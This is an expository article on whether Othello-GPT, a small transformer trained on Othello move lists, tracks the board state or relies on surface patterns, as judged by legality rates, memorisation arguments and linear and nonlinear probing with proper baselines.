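# Linear representations in game-trained language models: world model or repeated patterns?

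## Othello-GPT and the two readings of what it learned

Othello-GPT is a small language model that predicts the next move in a game of Othello, instead of the next word in a text. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on lists of moves, without giving it a picture of the board, the rules or a record of who won. After training, it almost always proposes a legal move. Researchers have since made it the standard test case for whether language models, by learning to predict sequences, come to model whatever produces them or only absorb regularities in the sequences themselves.

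Othello suits the question because a short program can work out what is on each of the 64 squares from any list of moves. Researchers can therefore compare what they find inside the network with the correct board. Nobody can describe the situation behind an ordinary paragraph of text that precisely.

### The game

In Othello, two players, Black and White, share an 8×8 board and a stock of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Rose's *Othello* (2005) gives the rules and the usual notation, which letters the columns a to h from left to right and numbers the rows 1 to 8 from top to bottom. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5, and Black moves first. Each move places a disc on an empty square, and it is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another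 of the same colour, with no gap in the line. The player then turns over every trapped disc. A player who has no legal move passes. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

These are the first four moves of Rose's sample game:

| Move | Player | Square played | Discs that turn over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | f5 | e5, to black |
| 2 | White | f6 | e5, to white |
| 3 | Black | e6 | e5, to black |
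| 4 | White | f4 | e4 and f5, to white |

After the opening moves f5, f6, e6, f4, the disc on e5 has changed colour three times, although e5 is not in the move list and never could be, since the four centre squares are full from the start. The disc that Black placed on f5 is now white. If someone copied the list onto a board, with a black disc for each of Black's moves, a white disc for each of White's, and the centre left as it began, three of the eight discs (e4, e5 and f5) would have the wrong colour. The copied board would allow Black to play c4 or f7 next, which are both illegal in the real position, and would rule out five of Black's nine legal moves. The problem grows as the board fills, because one move can then turn over many discs. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the game as highly volatile for this reason.

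Some facts about the board are much easier to get from the move list. A square is occupied if it is one of the four centre squares or appears in the list, so avoiding occupied squares takes no knowledge of colours. It is also usually easy to tell who made a move, since Black makes the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones. A pass shifts this count by one and is not recorded in the list. The list also does not directly show the discs' colours, which determine which empty squares are legal moves.

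### The network and its training

Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Given the moves so far, it assigns each square a probability of being the next move. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the average negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the move that was actually played.

Li and colleagues prepared two training datasets. The synthetic set has 20 million games of random legal moves. The championship set comes from two online archives of human tournament games, one with 7,605 games and the other with 132,921, and they used four fifths of these games for training. Most later studies examine the network trained on the synthetic games.

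When every legal move is equally likely, as in the uniform-random play that Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) describe in *From States to Dynamics*, the ideal forecast gives each legal square the same probability and every other square zero. After the four moves above, each of the nine legal squares gets one ninth. The set of legal squares depends only on the board and on whose turn it is, so a network that tracked both perfectly could make the ideal forecast, and more knowledge of the move list would not improve it. This does not hold for championship games, because human players prefer good moves and the ideal forecast has to favour the moves they choose.

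Othello-GPT is a transformer, like today's large language models, but much smaller. It has 8 layers, works with vectors of 512 numbers (its width), and has about 25 million adjustable weights.

1. The network looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each move in the list. These vectors start out random, and nothing in them indicates at first that two squares are neighbours.
2. Eight layers then update the vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the positions of earlier moves, and a feed-forward part, which does further computation at each position separately. No position receives information from later moves.
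3. From the final vector at the last position, a weighted sum yields a score for each of the 60 squares, and the network converts the scores to probabilities.

The residual stream is the running vector of 512 numbers at each move position. Each layer adds to it. The attention part turns the vector x into x + a(x), where a(x) is the combined output of eight attention heads, and the feed-forward part then adds its own term. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of notes on a 2021 post by Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and others at the AI company Anthropic, describes how this picture became the basis for most later work on the insides of transformers. In Othello-GPT, a representation of the board would have to be in the residual stream, because whatever the network has worked out about the position by the last layer can affect the prediction only through those 512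 numbers.

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, which also limits how it could compute the board. A person replaying a game updates the board after each move, up to 60 times in a row. Othello-GPT can make at most eight updates in a row, because information passes between positions in the move sequence only from one layer to the next. If it computes the board, it must process some moves in parallel rather than replay the game one move at a time.

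Researchers look for the board by training a probe, a separate classifier that reads a chosen fact, such as the contents of f5, from the network's activations. A fact has a linear representation if a weighted sum of the activations is enough to read it. Probes can recover the board from Othello-GPT, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes are enough if they label each square as mine, theirs or empty relative to the player to move. This shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

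### How often the moves are legal

Li and colleagues first tested only the networks' outputs. At each step of games not used in training, they checked whether the square with the highest probability was a legal move. The error rate was 0.01% for the network trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network with random weights.

An independent check found a similar result for the synthetic version. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) ran the released network on 1,000 new random games, and 58,958 of its 58,992 predictions (99.94%) were legal. Immediately after a pass, the rate was slightly lower, at 98.67%. The move list does not record passes, so a rule that simply alternated colours would look for the wrong player's moves at this point. To get the player right, the network needs some indication that the other player had no legal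 move, which depends on the colours on the board. The high rate after passes therefore suggests that the network uses information about those colours, but it is only a hint, because some squares are legal for both players and a prediction could be right by luck.

Checking only the favourite move is a lenient test, because a network can pass it while being badly wrong about the other squares. Cao and colleagues instead measured the total probability the network places on illegal moves, and found that it rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is consistent with the favourite move being legal nearly every time, since a network can give a legal square the highest probability and still place a noticeable share on illegal ones, especially near the end of the game.

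Much of the gap between 0.01% and 5.17% probably comes from the amount of data rather than from human games being poor material for learning the rules. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on growing portions of the same two datasets. The table shows the lowest and highest error rates among the seven when they had no earlier training on text.

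| Games in training | Error, synthetic | Error, championship |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 36–74% | 21–50% |
| 20,000 | 24–38% | 5–18% |
| 200,000 | 14–21% | – |
| 2 million | 8–16% | – |
| Full set | under 0.1% | 4–6% |

Models trained on 200,000 synthetic games made several times as many errors as models trained on the full championship set of about 140,000 human games, with each tested on games of its own kind. Human games are presumably easier to predict because players repeat openings and avoid most of the moves that random play produces. The full synthetic set is much larger, and the last tenfold increase in training games reduces the error from around 10% to almost nothing. This drop could mean that the networks begin to compute the board only after training on millions of games. It could also mean that they need this many games to learn a very large number of regularities.

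Yuan and Søgaard also tested the models on predicting two moves at a time. Even after training on the full synthetic set, between 2.8% and 5.5% of the results were illegal. If a model simply added its first predicted move to the list and predicted again, an error rate below 0.1% per move should give about 0.2% for two. Predicting two moves therefore seems to require more than accurate one-move prediction, though we can't tell from the error rate alone what else is needed.

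### Why recall cannot explain it, and what remains

The simplest deflationary explanation is that the network has stored its training games and looks up the answer. *Othello is Solved* (2023) estimates that there are roughly 10⁵⁸ possible games, based on about 10 available moves in each position and about 58 moves in a game. The synthetic training set has 2 × 10⁷ games, or two in every 10⁵¹ possible games. It also covers only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²⁸ distinct positions.

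Short openings, however, do recur. At 10 choices per move there are 10⁷ possible sequences of seven moves and 10⁸ of eight, so a set of 20 million games could cover most openings up to about that length. The first moves offer fewer choices (Black has four, then White has three), which extends the coverage somewhat. A network that relied on recall would therefore do well for perhaps the first ten moves and then meet sequences it had no record of for the remaining 45 or more. An average error of 0.01% over whole games is not consistent with this.

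Li and colleagues also tested the point directly. They trained a network on a new set of 20 million games, none of which started with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. (Their labels for the squares differ from the tournament notation that Rose uses.) This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate was still only 0.02%, on test sequences that were not in its training data.

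This test rules out recall of whole move lists, but it doesn't guarantee that the board positions are new to the network. As Li and colleagues note, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. In Rose's notation, f5, f6, e6 and e6, f6, f5 produce the same position. If all games starting with e6 were removed from the training data, the position after e6, f6, f5 would still appear there through the other order. The test is sound for Li and colleagues' purpose, which was to rule out memory of the input, because the network receives only moves.

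The test also provides no evidence against the model relying on short patterns. Twenty million games of 58 moves contain about 1.2 billion examples of a next move. There are 205,320 possible runs of three different squares, so each occurs more than 5,000 times on average. Runs of four occur about 100 times each on average. These figures are rough, since some runs are common and others impossible, but there is enough data to estimate what tends to follow almost any short run of moves. Leaving out games with a particular first move hardly changes this, because after the opening those games contain much the same short runs as the rest, and the excluded square still appears in the remaining games as a later move. The number of possible games is therefore a strong argument that the model didn't memorize whole games, but it isn't evidence against the model having learned local patterns.

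### The two readings

On the world-model reading, the network tracks the state of the game and predicts moves from it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes this as two steps, in which the network first updates its internal board and then uses that board to find the legal moves. These are separate claims, because a network might compute the board accurately and still choose its moves by a cruder method, or compute only a rough board and combine it with other cues.

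This reading grew out of work on chess. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on lists of chess moves and found that it predicted legal moves with high accuracy and appeared to track the position. They did not examine how the network represented the position, and Li and colleagues took up that question with Othello, a simpler game. They use "world model" to mean only an understandable model of the process that produces the training sequences. Yuan and Søgaard later named the idea the Othello World Model Hypothesis. Their version includes the board's layout, meaning which squares are adjacent. The layout is the same in every game, but the board state changes with every move, so evidence that a network has learned the layout does not show that it tracks the board state.

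On the frequent-pattern reading, the network predicts moves from common regularities in the lists, without tracking the state of the game. This reading draws on a general scepticism about language models. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that training on the form of language alone does not give a system access to meaning. A year later, Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Shmitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Its title became the usual shorthand for the view that a language model strings words together by how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. Li and colleagues apply this worry to Othello-GPT under the name "surface statistics", meaning a long list of correlations that does not reflect the causal process behind the sequence. They cite the parrots paper for the practical concern that a system built on accidental correlations may fail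 once its inputs no longer resemble its training data. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu frame the same dispute as one between genuine understanding and "mere stochastic mimicry".

The dispute over Othello-GPT is about how it predicts moves. Whether it understands anything is a separate question. A high rate of legal moves cannot settle how it makes its predictions, and Millière and Buckner explain why by distinguishing performance from competence. Two systems can produce the same outputs by different means, so outputs alone are weak evidence about the mechanism. Millière and Buckner also argue that an occasional illegal move does not prove that the network lacks an internal board, just as a slip of the tongue does not prove that a speaker does not know the grammar.

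The frequent-pattern reading has at least three versions, some stronger than others, depending on which patterns the sceptic means, and the evidence bears on each very differently.

In the weakest version of the repeated-patterns reading, the network stores game sequences and matches new ones against them. It would then play well in familiar openings, but elsewhere its error rate would be close to the untrained network's. The results from leaving one first move out of the training games rule this out for networks trained on synthetic games.

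**Local move statistics.** In this reading, the network has learned which squares tend to follow which, perhaps with some adjustment for how far the game has gone. After Black's f5, for example, White can only reply d6, f4 or f6, and a table of frequent pairs would contain that fact without representing the board. Because such a predictor depends on the order of recent moves, it could give different forecasts after f5, f6, e6 and after e6, f6, f5, although both sequences lead to the same board. A network that works only from the board must give the same forecast for both. If the network uses local statistics, it should also make errors wherever legality depends on a disc that changed colour many moves ago. Li and colleagues compare their error rates only with those of an untrained network, which leaves open how well the best predictor of this kind would do. It would do far better than the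 untrained network's 93% error rate. The answer may also differ between versions of Othello-GPT, as networks trained on human games behave differently from the one trained on synthetic games when two openings lead to the same board.

In the strongest version, the network can keep a record of the whole game that leaves out disc flips. Garg defines several summaries of this sort. The simplest uses only the move number and the square's location. A second adds whether the square was among the last four played, who played it, and how far it is from the latest move. The richest records whether anyone has played on the square, which player it was, and how many moves ago. Without the timing, the richest summary amounts to the copied board described earlier, which is right about every empty square and many of the colours.

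Two short games show how this version differs from real tracking. Rose's game continues with Black playing e3, so its first five moves are f5, f6, e6, f4, e3. Another legal game goes e6, f4, e3, f6, f5. In both, Black has played e3, e6 and f5, and White has played f4 and f6, so a record of who played where is the same. The boards differ in one disc, since f5 is white at the end of the first game and black at the end of the second. Because of that disc, White has six legal moves in the first position (c5, d2, d3, d6, d7 and f2) and only three in the second (d2, d6 and f2). A predictor that ignored flips would have to predict the same moves in both positions, so it would be wrong in at least one. A network that tracks the board should spread its probability over six squares in the first position and three in the second.

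The timing of moves narrows this difference. In the second game Black has just placed the disc on f5, so it cannot have flipped yet, whereas in the first it has been there for four more moves. A predictor that has learned that older discs are more likely to have changed colour could guess both cases correctly without working out any flips. Enough patterns of this kind are hard to tell apart from a network that computes the board, at least on games that resemble the training data.

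## Reading the board with a linear probe

The two five-move games compared above fill the same squares, but the disc on f5 ends up white in one and black in the other. If Othello-GPT tracks the board, its activations should differ between the two games, and a probe trained to read f5 should get both right. On the world-model reading, the same should hold for every square, however often its disc has changed colour. If the network only keeps a record of who played where and when, a probe should still find the empty squares easily and predict many of the colours correctly, but it should do worse on discs whose colour depends on a particular chain of captures.

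### The procedure

Probing does not change the network's weights. It requires the network, a large set of games, and an ordinary program that applies the rules of Othello.

1. The researcher runs the network on the games and saves the vector of 512 numbers at each move position, after one chosen layer.
2. The program replays the same games and records the contents of all 64 squares after each move. These are the labels.
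3. For each square, the researcher fits a classifier that predicts the label from the saved vector.
4. The researcher then checks how often the classifier is right on games it was not fitted to, and repeats the procedure for the other layers.

The linear probe for one square computes

p(x) = softmax(Wx),

where x is the saved vector and W is a table of 3 × 512 weights. The product Wx consists of three scores, one for each possible label, and each score is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Fitting adjusts W to reduce the average of −log p for the correct label. The whole board takes 64 × 3 = 192 rows of weights, and each row is a direction in the space of activations. Since adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, two directions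 per square are really enough: one to separate empty squares from occupied ones, and one to separate the two kinds of disc.

Li and colleagues also used a two-layer probe,

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)),

where W₂ turns the vector into a chosen number of intermediate values, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ turns the result into three scores. Without the ReLU step, the two tables of weights would multiply out to a single table and the probe would be linear again. With it, the probe can combine facts, for example by responding only when two conditions hold together.

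Li and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their vector-label pairs to the fitting set and the rest to the test set. Positions from the same game could therefore end up in both sets, and most squares are the same in consecutive positions. This could have slightly inflated the scores. Later experiments avoided the problem by holding out whole games for testing.

### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues labelled squares black, white or empty, as a human player would. Linear probes did poorly with these labels. Their error rate was 20.4% at the best layer of the network trained on synthetic games and 26.7% at the best layer of an untrained network. A probe that always predicted "empty" would have been wrong 47% of the time.

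The linear probe's 20% error rate includes empty squares, which are easy to identify because whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the move list, as Li and colleagues point out. If all the errors fell on occupied squares, the probe got about 43% of the discs wrong, which is not much better than tossing a coin for each one.

The two-layer probe did far better. After layer 7, its error rate was 26.2% on the untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one. Li and colleagues repeated the fitting with 100 random seeds, and the standard deviations never exceeded 0.1 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. On the network trained on championship games, the lowest error rate was 9.4%, or about six wrong squares per board, compared with about one for the network trained on synthetic games. Yet the championship network's top-ranked move is legal about 95% of the time.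 Either an approximate representation of the board is enough to choose legal moves, or the network stores part of the board in a form that these probes miss.

Li and colleagues concluded from the contrast between the two kinds of probe that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes another possibility, that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes the extreme case, in which a very powerful model used as the "probe" extracts the moves and works out the position from scratch. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, which had received the same moves, and this is partial evidence against that explanation. But training could have put the moves into a more convenient form without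 producing the board itself, and the probe could then have computed the board from them.

### Mine, theirs or empty

Nanda found the answer by looking at individual neurons. Some fired on alternate moves, odd in some games and even in others. One neuron responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was to move, and to the opposite colours when White was to move. In both cases the disc on D1 belongs to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the player to move. The neuron also seemed to respond only when C0, the next square on the same diagonal, was empty (Nanda's row numbers start at 0). Under these conditions, the player to move can capture the disc on D1 by playing C0.

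Nanda then fitted one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Each was nearly perfect on its own positions, and the direction for "black" in one was almost exactly the reverse of the direction in the other. A single probe fitted to all positions could use only one direction for "black", but the model's direction reversed after every move.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg fixed the problem by relabelling each disc as belonging to the player to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). They had up to 3.5 million games for fitting the probes, which converged after about 100,000 samples, and tested them on 1,000 held-out games. The table gives error rates in percent, with layers counted from 1. The first three columns of results come from Li and colleagues and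 the last from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg.

| After layer | Untrained, two-layer probe, black/white/empty | Trained, linear probe, black/white/empty | Trained, two-layer probe, black/white/empty | Trained, linear probe, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 25.4 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
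| 6 | 26.2 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 26.2 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 26.4 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

With the new labels, the simpler probe is more accurate than the more powerful one at every layer. Its accuracy rises from 90.9% after the first layer to 99.6% after the seventh, as one would expect if the network works out the board gradually. The directions also stay fairly stable across layers. Nanda fitted a probe at one layer and found that it still worked well two layers earlier, but less well further away.

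These accuracies are averages over single squares, but whether a move is legal depends on several squares at once. At 99.6% per square, the probe gets about one square wrong in every four boards. If errors were independent, it would get all 64 squares right on 77% of boards, or on 53% at the fifth layer's accuracy of 99.0%. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would make the actual shares higher.

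Accuracy also falls towards the end of the game, which could be partly due to the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg swap which colour counts as "mine" after every move in the list, which matches the player to move only until somebody passes. The labels are then reversed until the next pass. If a network kept track of the real player to move, its correct tracking would be scored as an error during that stretch, and passes are most common late in the game.

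Other groups have found the same coding in networks they trained themselves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained an eight-layer network on synthetic games and recovered the board linearly with "yours", "mine" and "empty" as labels. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, fitted separate linear probes for empty squares, the player's own discs and the opponent's, and accuracy again rose over the layers. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on chess models also succeed with relative labels and fail with "white" and "black".

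### Why the choice of labels matters so much

The relative labels and whose turn it is together determine the colours. A linear probe can read the relative labels but not the colours, because converting the labels to colours requires a multiplication.

Let c be the colour of a disc, +1 for black and −1 for white. Let s be the turn, +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Then m = c × s is +1 when the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent.

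| Disc | To move | c | s | m = c × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (mine) |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (theirs) |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (theirs) |
| White | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (mine) |

Suppose the network stores m and s along two directions and holds no other information about the colour. Any linear readout then has the form am + bs + k, for some numbers a, b and k. The readout must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones to recover the colour. The two rows with a black disc require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, and adding these gives k > 0. The two rows with a white disc require −a + b + k < 0 and a − b + k < 0, and adding these gives k < 0. Since k cannot be both positive and negative, no linear readout can recover the colour in all four cases.

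A well-placed threshold could still get three of the four cases right, but fitting the probe doesn't produce one. When the four cases are equally common, the loss is lowest with a, b and k all at zero, which gives black and white the same probability every time. In real games the cases are not quite equally common, because the player who has just moved tends to have more discs. After f5, f6, e6, f4, for example, White has five and Black has three. Knowing whose turn it is therefore gives a weak hint about colour, which may help explain why Li and colleagues' linear probes did slightly better than a coin toss on occupied squares.

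The two-layer probe can do the multiplication for one square with four intermediate values. It can score black as ReLU(m + s) + ReLU(−m − s), which is 2 when m and s agree and 0 when they differ, and white as ReLU(m − s) + ReLU(s − m), which is 0 when they agree and 2 when they differ. Since a disc is black exactly when m and s agree, the colour with the higher score is always correct. Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' probe had learned something like this, reading the turn and "my colour" from the network and combining them itself.

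Conversely, if the network stored c and s and nothing else about who owned the disc, a linear probe could read black and white but not mine and theirs. The probe's failure with one set of labels and its success with the other therefore show which version of the board the network represents linearly.

The relative version suits the game because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are described as mine and theirs. If every disc changed colour, Black's legal moves would become White's. With discs described as black and white, the rule would have to be stated separately for each player, and a neuron like the one Nanda found would need a second version for the other player.

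### Discs that have just flipped

With relative labels, a disc that stays the same color switches between "mine" and "theirs" on every move, because the turn changes, while a disc that flips keeps its label. For example, if White captures a black disc, the disc is "theirs" before the move, when White is to play, and still "theirs" afterward, when the disc is white and Black is to play.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also fitted linear probes to predict whether each square had flipped on the latest move. Most squares don't flip on any given move, so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always predicting no flip. They therefore reported the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted flips that are real with the share of real flips that the probe finds, and reaches 100 only if both are perfect. The score rose from 74.8 after the first layer to 94.8 after the fourth and peaked at 97.1 after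 the sixth.

This seems to count against the strongest version of the frequent-pattern reading, in which the network keeps a record of the game that leaves out flips, because such a network would have no obvious reason to hold accurate information about them. The score would be more persuasive alongside that of a simple guess, which Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg do not give for flips. Every legal move flips at least one disc right next to the new one, so a probe could find some flips just from where the latest disc landed.

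### Structure shared across squares

The 192 directions of a linear probe form an unordered collection, and nothing in the probe reflects that three directions concern each square or that 64 concern "mine". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether the directions are built from common parts. They adapted Smolensky's 1990 idea that a system represents a structure by binding each role (here a square) to whatever fills it (here mine, theirs or empty).

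Their probe learns a vector r for each of the 64 squares and a vector f for each of the three labels. It also learns a linear map M from the network's activations h to a small matrix B = M(h), which changes with the position. The score for a label on a square is

score = rᵀ B f.

The probe forms its 192 directions by combining each of the 64 square vectors with the same three label vectors. This constrains how the directions relate to one another. Once fitted, the probe is still linear in the activations, because r and f are fixed.

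At layer 7 of 8, this probe reached 99% accuracy with square vectors of 52 numbers and label vectors of two. One of the two label dimensions separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated mine from theirs. The probe had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for an ordinary linear probe. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because an ordinary probe has a redundant direction for every square and would have 65,536 parameters without them.

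Lee and colleagues also tested whether other compression would work as well, by shrinking an ordinary linear probe with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method that keeps the combinations of directions that contribute most to the weights. At about the same size as their own probe, the shrunken probe reached only 85% accuracy, and it needed about 50% more numbers to reach 99%. The test favours their design because they fitted their own probe for accuracy, whereas the decomposition only approximates the weights of a finished probe. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the directions share some structure.

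The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of each vector's nearest neighbours belonged to squares that touch on the board, and most of the others lay on the same row, column or diagonal. Lee and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in similarity between square vectors they could predict from the number of rows and columns separating the squares. They compared three probes:

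| What the probe was fitted to | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Real board positions, encoded with random vectors | 0.24 |
| Boards with randomly chosen labels | 0.03 |

The last row shows that the probe's design produces almost no layout by itself. The middle row shows that real positions produce some, presumably because the contents of neighbouring squares are related. The rest comes from the network, whose vectors for the squares started out random. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022 when they plotted their probes' weights. The plots resembled the board's grid, more clearly for the trained networks than for the untrained one.

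This is evidence that the network represents the layout of the board, but it is weaker evidence that the network tracks the position. Squares that appear close together in a move list are often close together on the board, so a network that had learned only local move statistics might also give them similar vectors. Lee and colleagues say that the directions can be factored in this way, but they do not claim that Othello-GPT has separate components for squares and labels or that it performs tensor products.

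### Why a linear result is stronger evidence, and what it leaves open

The main reason to prefer a linear probe is that it can compute very little by itself. Whether a capture flips a disc depends on several conditions holding at once, and a disc's present colour can depend on a long series of captures. A weighted sum cannot trace such a series. If a linear probe reads a disc correctly after its fourth flip, the network has probably already done most of the computation. With a two-layer probe, it is harder to tell how much of the computation the probe did.

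Another reason to use a linear probe is that it takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, as a neuron in a feed-forward layer does in its first step. Anything the probe can read is therefore available to the next layer's neurons in one step. Information that only a nonlinear probe can extract might need further processing before the network could use it.

A linear probe can still add up many weak clues. If the activations record who played on each square and how long ago, a weighted sum of those facts will often give the right colour even if the model has no representation of the board. The significance of the 99.6% score therefore depends on how well simple facts about the move list predict the same labels. Garg asks for this comparison with every probe score.

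A probe can also pick up a consequence of the thing it is supposed to read. Nanda found a set of neurons whose outputs lined up with the probe's "empty" directions, and at first thought they were dedicated to working out which squares were empty. But their outputs lined up even better with the directions that raise the score of a move to those squares. A move is legal only if its square is empty, so by the later layers a high score for a move is a good sign that the square is empty. Nanda's explanation is that the probe had partly learned to read the network's prediction.

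A linear probe can find only what a researcher thinks to look for. If Nanda had not questioned the labels, the linear probe results would still look like evidence that the network does not represent the board linearly. Du and colleagues also object that linear probes pick out whatever helps with classification and do little to show which separate features a layer contains. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can detect whether the latest move was legal, with nearly opposite directions for legal and illegal moves, even though the network saw only legal games in training. They also argue that decoding the state of a game does little to show whether a network has captured the rules by which one state leads to the next.

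None of these results shows that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to choose moves, since the probe would be just as accurate if the representation were a by-product. Some indirect evidence suggests that it does. Two directions for each of the 64 squares take up 128 of the network's 512 dimensions, which Nanda calls a major investment, and training would favour using that many dimensions only if it improved the predictions.

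The network also doesn't seem to keep a second linear copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that a probe read the board with 99.4% accuracy. When the researchers removed that probe's directions from the activations and fitted a new probe, its accuracy was 33%, which they describe as no better than random guessing among three labels. So if later layers read the board linearly, they have to read it from these directions. Whether they do is a causal question. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, who call probing correlational, addressed it separately by changing the activations along those directions.

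## What a probe score must be compared with

A probe's accuracy is evidence about a network only as far as it exceeds what someone could guess without the network. For example, a linear probe that reports whether d4 is occupied will always be right, even on a network that has learned nothing, because the four centre squares in Othello are full from the start. The 99.6% accuracy that linear probes reach on Othello-GPT for the whole board is harder to dismiss, but it needs the same comparison because part of any board is easy to guess.

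### Constant guesses

The simplest baseline is to guess that every square is empty. After t moves, 60 − t of the 64 squares are empty. The average over moves 1 to 59 is 30, so the guess is right for about 47% of squares. Garg measured 46% on random games. Li and colleagues give 47% as the guess's error rate, but this count suggests that 47% is its accuracy. If so, about 53% of squares hold a disc, and the linear black/white/empty probe with a 20.4% error rate misread roughly 38% of the discs rather than 43%, again assuming that all its errors fell on occupied squares.

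A better guess uses the square and the move number, since squares near the centre fill early and corners fill late. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* includes a baseline that guesses whatever each square most often contained at that move in 60,000 training games. It is right for 61.8% of squares, although the move number is all it uses from the game in progress.

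### An untrained network

A researcher can make a stronger comparison by running the same games through a network of the same design with random weights and fitting a new probe to its activations. Those activations still carry information about the moves, which the new probe can use. The difference between the trained network's probe score and this one is what training contributed.

On Li and colleagues' untrained network, the linear probe classified 73.3% of squares correctly at the best layer, and the two-layer probe did about one point better. Knowing which squares are occupied and guessing each disc's colour at random would give almost the same score as the linear probe (the 47% of squares that are empty plus half of the 53% that are occupied). The trained network scored 79.6% with a linear black/white/empty probe, a small gain over the untrained network, and 98.3% with a two-layer probe,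 a large gain.

The untrained baseline can vary a lot between studies. *Emergent Linear Representations* reports only 34–37% accuracy for a linear probe on a randomly initialised network. This is worse than answering "empty" every time, which a well-fitted probe should at least learn to do. The figure is close to the one third expected from guessing randomly among three labels, so it probably comes from a quirk of the fitting or scoring, and Li and colleagues' higher numbers are the safer comparison.

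Even a sound untrained baseline shows only that training added something. A probe's score would rise above that baseline even if the network had learned only which player moved where and had no record of captures.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A high score can also come from the probe, if it is flexible enough to learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked on parts of speech in English, which probes read from the activations of a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as

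selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The two larger probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the nonlinear one can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change conclusions about layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because word identities are easier to read from it.

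The method assumes that any success on the random task comes from the probe, not the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe tested, though another comparison in the paper suggested otherwise. Random tags depend on the word's identity, which a representation may well make easy to read.

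Othello has no obvious counterpart to a word type. If each of the 60 possible latest moves received a random label, a linear probe with 512 inputs could memorise all 60 labels wherever the latest move was easy to decode from the activations. Every probe would then have low selectivity, including probes that cannot compute a single capture. If each complete move list received a random label instead, every probe would fail to predict the labels in the test games, because hardly any of those lists would have appeared in the probe's training data.

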